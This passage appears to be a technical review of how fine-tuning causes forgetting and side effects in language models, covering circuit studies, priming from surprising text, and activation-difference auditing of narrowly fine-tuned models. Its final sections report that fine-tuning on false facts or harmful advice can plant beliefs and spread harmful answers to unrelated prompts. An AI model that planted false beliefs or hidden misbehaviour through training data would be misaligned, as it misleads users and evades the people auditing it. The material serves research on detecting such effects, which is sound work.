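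*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* suggests that fine-tuning on worked reasoning repurposed some features that the base and fine-tuned models shared, and suppressed others that only the base model used. Repurposing a feature damages any skill that relied on it, but a suppressed feature might work again without the suppression.

### Supervised and reinforcement training

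*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters, on science questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from a dataset. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers in groups of 64, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Earlier studies had found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, and the researchers wanted to know whether it also preserves more of a model's circuits.

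They introduce a measure called differential circuit vulnerability, which is how much more a circuit degrades under one training method than under another. To find the circuits, they gave each attention head a mask value m between 0 and 1 and mixed its outputs from two versions of a chemistry question:

mixed output = (1 − m) × output on original question + m × output on altered question

The altered question might name a different molecule, for instance. The researchers trained the mask values to make the model give the altered question's answer, with a penalty that kept most values low. A head with a high value therefore carries information that helps decide the answer. They call a head vulnerable if

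m after supervised training < m after reinforcement learning − δ

where δ is a chosen margin. A head can meet this condition without having degraded at all. If its value was 0.3 in the base model, stayed at 0.3 under supervised training and rose to 0.8 under reinforcement learning, it would count as vulnerable for any margin below 0.5.

The comparison with the base model is more informative. The base model's circuit contained 297 attention heads, or 51.6% of the model's total. After supervised training, the circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original heads. After reinforcement learning, it had about 296 and included 68% of the original heads. In the runs that reached high scores on the science questions, supervised training kept 63.5% of the original heads after one epoch and 59.0% after two, while reinforcement learning kept 69.8% after one epoch and 72.5% after two.

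These circuits are so large that chance alone would produce much of the overlap. A random choice of 265 heads would include about 46% of the originals, and a random choice of 296 about 51%. The overlap was therefore only 6 points above chance after supervised training and 17 points above after reinforcement learning. The search for heads may also give different results each time. Repeating it on the base model would show how many heads drop out even when the model hasn't changed, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

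The model learned the science questions faster with supervised training than with reinforcement learning. Rojas Nunez and colleagues report that supervised training also made it forget more on tests of skills such as common sense, instruction following and programming, but they give no benchmark scores. The two methods preserved the circuit about equally well while the model was still poor at the science questions. At the highest science scores, reinforcement learning preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the circuit.

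In this experiment, the model trained with reinforcement learning forgot less, even though its outputs on the tests of old skills had the larger KL divergence from the base model's. This does not fit the common explanation that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it keeps the model's outputs closer to those of the base model. Rojas Nunez and colleagues infer that the model's outputs changed while much of the computation behind them survived.

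KL divergence from the base model doesn't measure whether training moved the probabilities towards the right answer or away from it. Suppose the base model gives the right one of two answers a probability of 60%. If training raises that to 95%, the divergence is 0.56, and the model still chooses correctly. If training lowers it to 45%, the divergence is only 0.05, but the model now chooses the wrong answer.

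The circuit measurements are weaker evidence about forgetting than they appear, because the researchers found the circuits using chemistry questions, which belong to the task they were training. Training on science questions is likely to change the circuit for science questions. To show that damage caused the forgetting, they would need to find and measure the circuits for the forgotten skills.

The order of training also complicates the case for damage. According to the paper, reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so any heads that supervised training had removed from the circuit must have returned during further training on science questions. Heads that come back so easily were probably not destroyed, though the second stage could have retrained them. The study fits both damage and overshadowing, because supervised training also concentrated the new skill in a few highly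 influential heads, which might equally well have overshadowed other skills.

The size of a change is a poor guide to the damage it does, because neither study found that training mainly alters the components that matter most. Li and colleagues saw the largest changes in internal representations in roughly the last tenth of the layers, which was often not where the important edges were. Rojas Nunez and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much the base model depended on a head and how much that head's mask value changed.

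### Longer pretraining and fragile weights

The same change may do more harm in some models than in others. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining makes a model's weights more sensitive to later changes. They gave the same kind of instruction tuning to versions of OLMo-1B, an open model, saved at different points in its pretraining.

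Before tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After tuning, it was up to 3% worse than the other on a test of instruction following and about 2% worse on several reasoning and knowledge tests. It performed about as well as a version pretrained on half as many tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

These saved versions came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had also trained at lower rates. To separate the effect of longer pretraining from that of lower learning rates, the researchers pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more harm to the models with longer pretraining. With enough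 noise, extra pretraining first improved the noised model and then made it worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

The noise test comes closest to excluding overshadowing. Random noise doesn't train the model towards any particular answer, so no strengthened pathway can explain the loss. Fine-tuning, however, can disturb old weights and strengthen a new pathway in the same step. The drop in OLMo-1B therefore fits both explanations, although the noise test makes damage more plausible.

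Springer and colleagues use a two-layer linear network to explain the growing sensitivity. During pretraining, this network learns features one at a time, starting with the largest. If d is the number of dimensions and γ the standard deviation of noise added to each weight, learning one more feature of size σ changes the loss after noise, in the simplest case, by

σ × (2dγ² − σ)

A negative result means the extra feature helps. With 100 dimensions and γ = 0.05, the term 2dγ² is 0.5. A feature of size 2 lowers the final loss by 3, but a feature of size 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Late in pretraining, the network adds only small features, which each bring little benefit and add another way for noise to distort the output.

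Similarly, fine-tuning can't disturb a feature that the network hasn't learned, because that feature stays at zero. A feature it has learned moves from the size that suits the old task to the size that suits the new one, and the loss on the old task rises by roughly the square of the difference. That loss can therefore rise more when the network has learned more features. This theoretical model assumes that fine-tuning overwrites the old values, and so assumes the damage too.

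Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the fragility to sharpness, which describes how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from a good solution. For a small move in the sharpest direction from the bottom of a valley,

rise in loss ≈ ½ × sharpness × distance²

so doubling the sharpness doubles the harm from the same move. They argue that the falling learning rate in pretraining leads models into sharper regions. In the small models that Springer and colleagues trained, the rate fell to zero in every run, yet those with longer pretraining were still more sensitive. The final learning rate alone can't explain that, though longer runs also spend more steps at low rates.

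The learning rate during fine-tuning can also affect how much a model forgets, even when it learns the new task equally well. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters and compared them at the same loss on the new data. Those trained at higher rates had lost more general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from the base model's.

Other work also suggests that a long-trained model doesn't have to forget. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that moving gradually from the pretraining objective to instruction tuning, or mixing in old data throughout, reduced the overtraining effect in OLMo-1B. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining could make language models less stable under fine-tuning, but the trend wasn't consistent.

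Springer and colleagues did not see overtraining in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, even after 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model. The effect might appear in larger models after longer training, but we can't tell from these experiments.

### Words that the new data never use

In Masip and colleagues' simple network, features that a new task didn't use stayed as they were. But the unembedding, which produces the logits, has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, and training changes a token's row even when the token never appears. Han, Song and Park (2026) argue in *A Deafening Silence* that this causes much of the forgetting when new data use only part of a model's vocabulary.

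If token t isn't the correct next token, the gradient on its row is

gradient = p_t × h

where p_t is the token's probability and h is the model's internal vector at that position. Each step therefore lowers the token's logit slightly. The push is tiny if the token is already improbable, but Adam, a widely used training algorithm, makes its effect much larger:

step = learning rate × average gradient / (√(average squared gradient) + ε)

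When the gradient keeps the same sign and size, the fraction is close to 1 no matter how small the gradient is. A small but consistent gradient can therefore move a weight about as far as a large one.

In the worked example, ordinary gradient descent pushed pathway B's strength down about a twentieth as hard as it pushed A's up. Adam would move both at roughly the same rate, so B could fall from 4 to 0 while A rose from 2.5 to 6.5, and the weakening of B would account for a large share of the damage instead of a small one.

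Han and colleagues trained models on 40 million tokens of Korean text and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English and code. To locate the forgetting, they repeated the training with one group of weights frozen at a time. The table shows the percentage of the forgetting that each freeze prevented. Within each model, the frozen groups contained the same number of weights, chosen from those with the smallest typical gradients.

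| Model | Output rows frozen | Input rows frozen | Attention and MLP weights frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31.4 | 2.6 | 11.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3 | −1.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.0 | shared with output | 12.3 |

Freezing the output rows didn't reduce what the models learned about Korean, so the new pathways were probably about as strong as without freezing. Yet a third to a half of the forgetting disappeared. Overshadowing by the new skill can't easily explain this, so this result is better evidence for damage than the freezing experiment by Li and colleagues.

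However, when Han and colleagues edited the altered rows after training, they recovered less than 5% of the lost performance. Other weights may have adapted to the altered rows by then, so the old values no longer fitted. Freezing a component during training and repairing it afterwards can therefore lead to very different conclusions about where the forgetting occurs.

Raising ε for the output matrix worked much better, because it shrinks the updates to weights that receive tiny gradients. With a typical gradient of 10⁻⁶, an ε of 10⁻⁴ reduces the update to about a hundredth of its usual size. In seven settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters, this prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting without harming the new skill. In an eighth setting, training was so unstable that the method failed.

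The finding applies less to fine-tuning on ordinary English instructions, which share much of their vocabulary with the old data. In that setting, freezing the output matrix prevented at most 3% of the forgetting in the two models with separate input and output matrices. Freezing the MLP blocks prevented 28% to 45% across three models, but reduced learning by 4% to 15%. This result is again consistent with both explanations, because the blocks could contain damaged old circuits, a new pathway or both.

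### Training copies instead of the originals

If forgetting comes from overwriting old weights, one remedy is to train new weights and leave the old ones alone. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* does this by copying the neurons in a model's MLP blocks. If Y is the neurons' output and W the matrix that carries it back to the residual stream, the enlarged block computes

Y × ½W + Y × ½W = YW

The enlarged model therefore behaves exactly like the original at first. Training then changes only the copies, which add about 60% to the original parameter count if every layer has them.

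The researchers tested this on Gemma3-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on translation, judging whether one science statement follows from another, science questions and mathematics, and measured forgetting with WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Ordinary fine-tuning on translation or on judging statements reduced WinoGrande accuracy to almost zero. With the copies, accuracy stayed close to its original level, and the model learned the new tasks about as well or better. On mathematics, the model did best when part of the original blocks was also trained, but this made WinoGrande accuracy decline gradually when many layers had copies.

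The copies also preserved the model's function vectors better. After training on science statements, similarity to the original vector was 0.95 with the copies and 0.28 with ordinary fine-tuning. For translation, the figures were 0.76 and 0.58. These results fit the idea that protecting old weights protects old circuits, but they would also fit if the method only kept a new signal from overpowering the old one.

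The collapse to almost zero points towards overshadowing. Each WinoGrande question has two possible answers, so a model that had lost its common sense but still picked one would score about 50%. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving either answer in the expected form, perhaps because it was replying in the style of its new task.

The baseline may also have caused unusually heavy forgetting. Its learning rate was 0.001, 50 times the rate Li and colleagues used for a model of similar size. Higher rates tend to cause more forgetting, so ordinary fine-tuning at a lower rate might have done much better. The method also doesn't fully protect the old computation, because the copies initially supply half of every MLP block's output and training can change that half.

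Another experiment in *Grow, Don't Overwrite* shows that a model can forget without any change to its old weights. The researchers froze the original model, added new layers that started at zero, and trained only those layers. The model still forgot severely, and it forgot more as they added more layers. The new layers must have interfered with circuits whose weights were intact, and deleting those layers would restore the original model exactly.

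## One new fact that turns up in unrelated answers

Most of the fine-tuning runs described so far used hundreds or thousands of examples, but a single short text can have side effects too. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on an invented passage about hurricanes that ended by linking the feeling of joy to the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water. They call this priming, after the psychological effect in which one experience influences how a person responds to a related one.

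### The texts and the scores

Sun and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to produce 1,320 short texts. Each contains one of 12 keywords from four themes: colours (mauve, vermilion, purple), places (Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada), jobs (nutritionist, electrician, teacher) and foods (ramen, haggis, spaghetti). The 110 texts for each keyword fall into 11 categories, from true facts through exaggerations and falsehoods to randomly shuffled words.

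The model learned each text in a separate run, while it was also training on ordinary instructions or Wikipedia articles. At every training step it processed a minibatch of eight examples. The researchers replaced one of the eight with the chosen text for 20 consecutive minibatches in the instruction runs and 40 in the Wikipedia runs. They then gave the model unfinished sentences on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and measured the keyword's probability as the next token. The priming score is

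priming = average over test prompts of [p_after(keyword | prompt) / p_before(keyword | prompt)]

and the memorisation score is the same ratio for the training text itself:

memorisation = p_after(keyword | text before it) / p_before(keyword | text before it)

Here is one priming score worked out with invented probabilities for "vermilion":

| Prompt about the colour of | Before training | After training | Ratio |
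|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 200 |
| Polluted water | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 60 |
| Skin | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 40 |

The average of the three ratios is 100. If the keyword's probability in the hurricane text rose from 0.00001 to 0.9, the memorisation score would be 90,000.

A priming score can be high even when the model rarely gives the wrong answer. In this example, "vermilion" never has a probability above 2%. Sun and colleagues therefore also let a model write freely, and found that the keyword appeared more often as the score rose. In many cases the keyword displaced an answer that had been very probable before, such as grey for sand. One reply described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion", so at least in that case the model still gave the old answer too.

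### Surprise as a predictor

Sun and colleagues compared eight measurements they could make before training, including a text's length, its readability and the model's loss on it. The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword where it appeared in the text. Priming was common when this probability was below about one in a thousand and rare when it was higher.

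A priming score is a ratio, so a keyword that starts out very improbable on the test prompts could get a high score from a tiny increase in probability. This can't explain the pattern within a single keyword, because all 110 of its texts share the same test prompts and starting probabilities.

The pattern held in two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, a version of PaLM 2 tuned to follow instructions, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 7B. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and it is still unknown whether the same threshold applies to much larger or newer ones.

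Three presentations of the text were enough to make the relationship between surprise and priming clear, even when the text appeared in only one of every 20 minibatches. When the model was trained on two texts with different themes at the same time, each caused about as much priming as a single text did.

Priming was much weaker on prompts about other themes, but still present. For example, after learning the vermilion text, a model was far less likely to produce the word in a sentence about countries or jobs than in one about colours. In the strength-and-gate model, the new pathway's gate is fairly open on other colour prompts and nearly closed elsewhere.

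The researchers also put each text in the prompt instead of training on it. Surprise then predicted priming much less well, which suggests that the pattern depends on how training changes the weights and not just on the model's exposure to surprising text.

### The number 79

An earlier experiment suggests a second condition besides surprise. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter PaLM model on five invented facts, each phrased in about 200 different ways. One was that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago. After training, the model also used 79 for mammals' running speed, the distance they travelled and their DNA content.

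The researchers repeated the test with two other versions of each fact that contained the same keywords. One was an ordinary, sensible passage, and the other was the invented fact with most of its words jumbled. Both caused significantly less priming than the original.

Surprise easily explains the result for the sensible passage but not for the jumbled one, where the keywords were presumably improbable too. The context may explain the difference. In the invented fact, 79 is a quantity in a grammatical sentence about mammals, and the test prompts also ask for quantities. In the jumbled version, 79 comes between "came" and "toilet", so whatever pathway the training strengthened there would have been less likely to become active on the test prompts.

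### Two ways to reduce priming

If surprise causes priming, making the keyword less surprising should reduce priming. Sun and colleagues tested this in the 2025 study with a method they call stepping-stone rewriting. They asked Gemini to rewrite a text with an improbable keyword, keeping the content the same but putting an explanation and a closely related word before the keyword. They then trained the model on the rewritten text.

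One original text claims that a ripe banana's primary colour is vermilion. The rewritten version first describes the banana as bright red-orange, then gives vermilion as the more accurate name. The earlier description makes "vermilion" much more probable when the model reaches it.

The second method, which they call ignore-topk, leaves the text alone and edits the weights after training:

new weight = old weight + change × mask

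The mask is 0 for the largest 8% of changes in each group of parameters and 1 for the rest. The weights that changed most therefore return to their old values, and the other 92% keep their new ones. The table shows the approximate median reduction in priming.

| Model | Stepping-stone rewriting | Discarding the largest changes |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 96% |
| Gemma 2B | 50% | 70% |
| Llama 7B | 50% | 50% |

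The rewriting test used the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all. This choice probably exaggerates the benefit of rewriting, because extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. But it is unlikely to explain the whole reduction, because simple paraphrases, and texts that spelled out the consequences of the odd claim, reduced priming less.

A more serious problem is that the score measures only the keyword. Rewriting moves some of the surprise to the intermediate words, and a model that began to call sand "bright red-orange" would still count as improved. Sun and colleagues mention synonyms as future work.

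The researchers discovered the second method, which discards the largest changes and keeps the rest, by accident. Keeping only the largest 15% of the changes had preserved both memorisation and priming, whereas keeping only the next-largest 15% reduced priming. Discarding the top 4% had only a mild effect, so they settled on 8%, which didn't reduce the model's ability to predict Wikipedia text.

Sun and colleagues report that both methods left memorisation largely intact, but the memorisation score can stay high despite a substantial loss. In the invented example, the score would still be 30,000 if the keyword's final probability fell from 0.9 to 0.3.

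In the 2024 study, Sun and colleagues had done almost the opposite. Every 500 training steps, they kept only the largest 15% of the weight changes. This erased the invented fact almost completely but largely preserved what the model had learned from its ordinary fine-tuning data.

The two results may be compatible because the new text appeared at very different rates. In the 2024 erasure test, an invented fact could appear as rarely as once in 800 steps, so the largest changes probably came from the ordinary data. In the 2025 study, the odd text was in every minibatch, so its surprising keyword could have caused many of the largest changes. That would explain why discarding the largest changes removes priming in the 2025 study, while discarding the smaller ones removes the fact in the 2024 test.

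*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) leaves the most surprising tokens out of the training loss to reduce forgetting. This isn't an option when those tokens state the fact the model is supposed to learn.

### How well priming fits interference

The size of the first gradient can't explain the threshold, because it is almost the same for a token with a probability of 10⁻³ as for one with a probability of 10⁻⁵. Improbable tokens do produce large gradients, as in the worked example, and *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) makes a similar argument about positions where the model is uncertain.

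The total distance that training has to cover differs much more. Suppose training raises the keyword's probability to 90% by increasing its logit, and that a related prompt receives 0.4 of the increase, the same leak as in the worked example:

| Keyword's probability before training | Logit increase needed | Keyword's odds on the related prompt multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 4.4 | 6 |
| 10⁻³ | 9.1 | 38 |
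| 10⁻⁵ | 13.7 | 241 |

The strength-and-gate model therefore predicts that more surprising texts cause more priming, as Sun and colleagues found. But it predicts a gradual increase, so a sharp change near 10⁻³ would need another cause, such as a threshold inside the network that keeps small leaks from affecting its output.

This model also predicts that priming should grow as the language model memorises the text, because the same increase in strength drives both. Sun and colleagues checked this over the first five training steps and found that the memorisation and priming scores rose together in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama. Even the instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2, which has the same architecture, showed a significantly different relationship between the scores from the original. A fixed gate can't account for these differences, though gates that vary between texts or change during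 training might. Sun and colleagues write that the mechanism "still eludes us".

They measured outputs and didn't identify any circuit, so interference is only a plausible explanation. The closest they came to a removal test was discarding the largest weight changes, which lowered the probability of the new keyword. But the priming score doesn't show whether the old answer came back. Measuring the probability of "gray" for sand before training, after training and after discarding those changes would help distinguish overshadowing from damage.

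### Later work on the mechanism

Two later studies examined related side effects of learning new facts by measuring how often a model gets old facts wrong. Neither repeated the vermilion experiment, in which Sun and colleagues measured how often one new word appears.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* bases its conclusion about overlap on an experiment in which a model was taught which countries invented places were in. Some names were built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. After it learned a million facts about places with realistic names, its accuracy on facts it already knew fell by 39 percentage points. With random identifiers, it never fell by more than 4 points.

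The country was new information in both cases, so novelty alone doesn't determine how far the effect spreads. With 10,000 facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for the least realistic names, and by 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names contained less random text and their internal vectors became more similar to those of real cities.

The paper explains this with a formula close to the strength-and-gate model. If one training step teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece, the effect on an answer y for Milan is

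change in logit of y = learning rate × (how strongly the step favours y) × (overlap of Bergadena and Milan)

The overlap is the dot product of the model's internal vectors for the two places. On this account, surprise affects the size of the push towards Greece, and overlap determines which old facts receive it. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once the logit for Greece is higher than the logit for Italy.

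This would be overshadowing, but the old pathway may not have stayed intact. The formula assumes that the internal vectors for old places stay fixed. In the same experiments, the model's vectors for these places moved about twice as far during training on realistic names as during training on random identifiers. According to the paper, the interference could impair recall without erasing the stored fact.

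A penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities reduced the drift to about the level seen with random identifiers. In a separate test with real facts, the same penalty cut the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. A penalty on changes to the weights did little unless it was strong enough to impair learning.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in attention. They taught models the birth year, death year, university and field of study of invented people, then fine-tuned the models on questions about other people they had never encountered. When every fine-tuning question about one attribute concerned an unknown person, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people the models knew. Accuracy also fell for other attributes and for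 real-world facts.

The models' attention to the person's name was weaker when they produced the answer. Adding a penalty that kept the attention outputs close to their original values reduced the errors, so changes in attention probably contribute to them. But on the real-world questions, the errors decreased even though attention to the names weakened further, which means weaker attention to names can't be the whole explanation.

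Finishing the training with familiar facts also helped. When these made up the last 20% of the data, the model was nearly as accurate on the invented people as one trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples randomly into the training data helped less.

Dang and colleagues also tested whether errors spread through similar wording or similar meaning. They wrote four variants of each reasoning task and measured how much worse the model did on them after learning new facts through the original task:

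| Variant | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | 18.8% | 16.6% |
| Different wording | 6.7% | 5.9% |

Wording clearly mattered more than meaning here. The earlier comparison of related and unrelated concepts found a larger role for meaning, but it measured how well a model learned new concepts, not how errors spread to old ones. The results for invented places don't show which matters more, because a name like "Bergadena" both shares pieces of text with real names and resembles them in meaning.

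The same ambiguity affects the vermilion result. The hurricane text contains the phrase "the color vermilion", and the test prompts about sand and polluted water also contain the words "the color". Priming may have been stronger within a theme because of this shared wording rather than because the model connects all questions about colour. Prompts such as "Sand is usually", which call for a colour without using the word, would help separate the two explanations.

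## Traces of a narrow fine-tune on unrelated text

In the vermilion experiment, Sun and colleagues found much weaker priming on themes other than colour. They measured only outputs, so the new pathway could still have been active on those themes but too weak to change the next word.

In October 2025, researchers introduced the Activation Difference Lens, a method for examining a model's internal vectors, or activations. They ran models and their narrowly fine-tuned versions on the same random web text. The difference between the two sets of activations often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it.

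### Reading the difference

The lens uses the residual stream in the middle layer of the model. For each of the first five token positions, the researchers averaged the difference over 10,000 texts:

δ_j = average over texts of [h_tuned(j) − h_base(j)]

Here h(j) is the model's internal vector at position j. Averaging cancels the part of the change that varies from text to text and keeps the part common to all texts.

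The result is a list of numbers, which the researchers translated into words in two ways. The logit lens applies the unembedding to δ as if it were the model's final vector. Patchscope, which worked better, gives the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats arbitrary words, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", and ends in a question mark. It then replaces the activation at the question mark with a rescaled δ and records which tokens the model predicts next. The researchers used three such prompts and kept only tokens that ranked highly with all three, because the words in a prompt can also affect the prediction.

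They also used δ to steer the model, by adding a multiple of it at every position while the model wrote.

One of their models was trained on 40,000 synthetic documents containing false baking tips, such as setting the oven to 450°F and using butter straight from the freezer. On the first token of unrelated web text, its activation difference translated into words such as "Cake", "Culinary" and "masterful". Across the models they studied, steering shifted answers to unrelated requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, towards the topic and style of the training data.

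In an early test, the researchers added the difference to a base model, which then wrote scientific-sounding documents about cake baking without the false tips. At least in that test, the difference seems to have carried the topic and format of the training data but not its claims.

### How much an investigator could recover

The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six had learned to play a guessing game with a secret word, and one had learned to prefer cats by training on sequences of numbers.

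To test how informative the differences were, the researchers gave an automated investigator based on GPT-5 the translated tokens and examples of steered and unsteered text, and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning was for. A comparison investigator received only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. Both could ask the base and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions. Another language model then graded their conclusions from 1 to 5.

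| Investigator | Questions available | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 required only the broad topic, such as cake baking, so the 91% doesn't mean the investigator recovered the false tips. For those models, a grade of 4 required about a quarter of the key facts in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly. An investigator based on Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the one based on GPT-5, and three grading models largely agreed.

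Full fine-tuning left slightly stronger traces than LoRA did, so the traces were not a side effect of LoRA. They were still readable when the researchers compared a fine-tuned chat model with the pretrained model from before any chat training, although that difference included everything chat training had changed.

### Whether the pathway is active on every text

Because δ is an average, a large value doesn't prove that the pathway is active on all inputs. A shift of 2 on every text gives the same δ as a shift of 20 on one text in ten and none on the rest.

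The first few tokens also give a gate little information about a document's topic. Each position in these models can use only the text up to that point, and in the Gemma models the first token is a marker that opens every text. That marker doesn't indicate whether the document is about cake or tax law, so even a pathway that becomes selective at later positions might be active there.

The traces generally weakened further into a text, but the researchers could still detect them more than 100 tokens in. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the cake documents, the average differences pointed in similar directions over the first 256 positions, except at the first token. This looks more like a persistent shift than a brief effect at the start.

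*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examines the vectors that LoRA matrices add on individual tokens, rather than averages, after fine-tuning on several narrow tasks. It takes the vectors from the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 of an unrelated description of the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the LoRA matrices were adding vectors along nearly the same line on both texts.

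However, cosine similarity ignores length. A vector of length 0.1 and one of length 10 have a similarity of 1 if they point the same way. In the strength-and-gate model, the length shows how far the gate is open. The finding therefore shows that one pathway operates on both kinds of text, but not that it is equally active on them.

Together, these results are good evidence that narrow fine-tuning can leave a pathway active on unrelated text. It is less clear how strongly the pathway responds to each text.

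### Whether it changes the answer

Steering exaggerates the pathway's effect, so it can't show that the pathway affects ordinary answers. The researchers first rescaled the difference to the typical length of the model's activations, then looked for the greatest strength at which the text still made sense. A shift too small to matter in normal use could have a large effect at that strength.

Translating a vector into words doesn't show that it affects the output either. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) modifies the logit lens to address this. It multiplies the difference by a matrix that estimates how a change in that layer affects later computation, then applies the unembedding.

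The developers of the original lens tested the effect more directly with a version of the removal test. If u is the difference scaled to length 1, they replaced each activation in the fine-tuned model with

h_new = h_tuned − [(h_tuned − h_base) · u] u

This returns the activation to its base-model value along one direction and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if the value along u was 1 in the base model and 5 after fine-tuning, it goes back to 1. The researchers did this at every position and measured the change in loss for three small models, averaged over three sets of false facts.

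The loss on the training documents rose in all three models, so the shift had been helping them predict those documents. The loss on ordinary text fell in the Qwen and Llama models, so the shift had been making their predictions of that text worse. Restoring unrelated directions had almost no effect in these two models. In Gemma, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, by about as much as when the researchers restored unrelated directions. They think fine-tuning had changed Gemma's representations so much that restoring any direction disrupted them.

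This supports the claim that the pathway affects predictions on unrelated text, but a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a different answer. If the probability of the correct token rises from 40% to 42%, the loss on that token falls by about 0.05, and the model's top-ranked token will usually be the same.

The test also can't fully distinguish overshadowing from damage, because copying in the base model's value removes what fine-tuning added along that direction and also restores any useful information that fine-tuning erased there. Subtracting the average difference δ would be more informative, since it removes the constant shift without copying anything from the base model's run on that text.

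Ordinary answers seem to have revealed the training topic much less often than the activations did. The investigator that could ask 50 questions but couldn't see activation differences failed to identify even the broad topic for most of the models. It did well on the guessing-game models, whose answers openly mentioned their game. The other models' answers may still have changed, since an investigator looking for a topic could easily miss small changes in wording or accuracy.

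*Believe It or Not* (2025) measured one such change. Models that had learned false facts from synthetic documents mentioned them in contexts where the original model would not. The pathway can therefore change what a model writes outside its training task. But mentioning a false fact out of context isn't the same as failing at an old task, and neither this result nor the change in loss shows that an old skill was outcompeted.

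### Mixing in unrelated data

The developers of the lens think the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by representing cake all the time.

They tested this by adding ordinary web text to the 40,000 synthetic documents, using three small models and three sets of false facts. Adding 4,000 web texts significantly weakened the traces, and in the Llama model reduced them to the baseline level. With equal amounts of both, the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. With twice as much web text as synthetic text, steering had almost no effect beyond the baseline in any model, but some relevant tokens still appeared in Qwen.

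However, the models also learned the false facts less well, as measured by a score that combined multiple-choice questions, open questions and a comparison of true and false accounts. The score fell most in Llama, where the trace had also disappeared fastest, so part of that improvement may reflect weaker learning. Using fewer synthetic documents involved a similar trade-off.

Mixing also changed the result of the removal test. In models trained with twice as much web text, restoring the base model's values raised the loss on the training documents by only about half as much as before. On ordinary text, it now raised the loss slightly instead of lowering it, so the remaining shift was apparently no longer harmful there.

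Blocking the shift directly was less effective. The researchers removed the directions of the five average differences from the middle layer throughout fine-tuning, but substantial traces remained. The model may have learned to represent the same signal along other directions, since doing so still lowered the loss on the synthetic documents.

Mixing unrelated conversations into the harmful-advice data weakened the traces, but the models gave harmful answers to other questions only slightly less often, if at all. The topic of the bad advice affected how often this happened much more than the mixing did. The constant shift is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause of the harmful answers.

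Results from other studies also vary with the kind of behaviour and the data in the mix:

| Study | Data added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Believe It or Not* | An equal amount of web text | Models mentioned the implanted facts less, but still somewhat more than the base model did |
| *Conditional misalignment* (2026) | Safe recipes without fish, alongside poisonous fish recipes | No harmful answers to general questions, but some in contexts related to fish or the sea |
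| *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) | Ordinary text making up 90% or 99% of the data | Misalignment scores rose slightly instead of falling |

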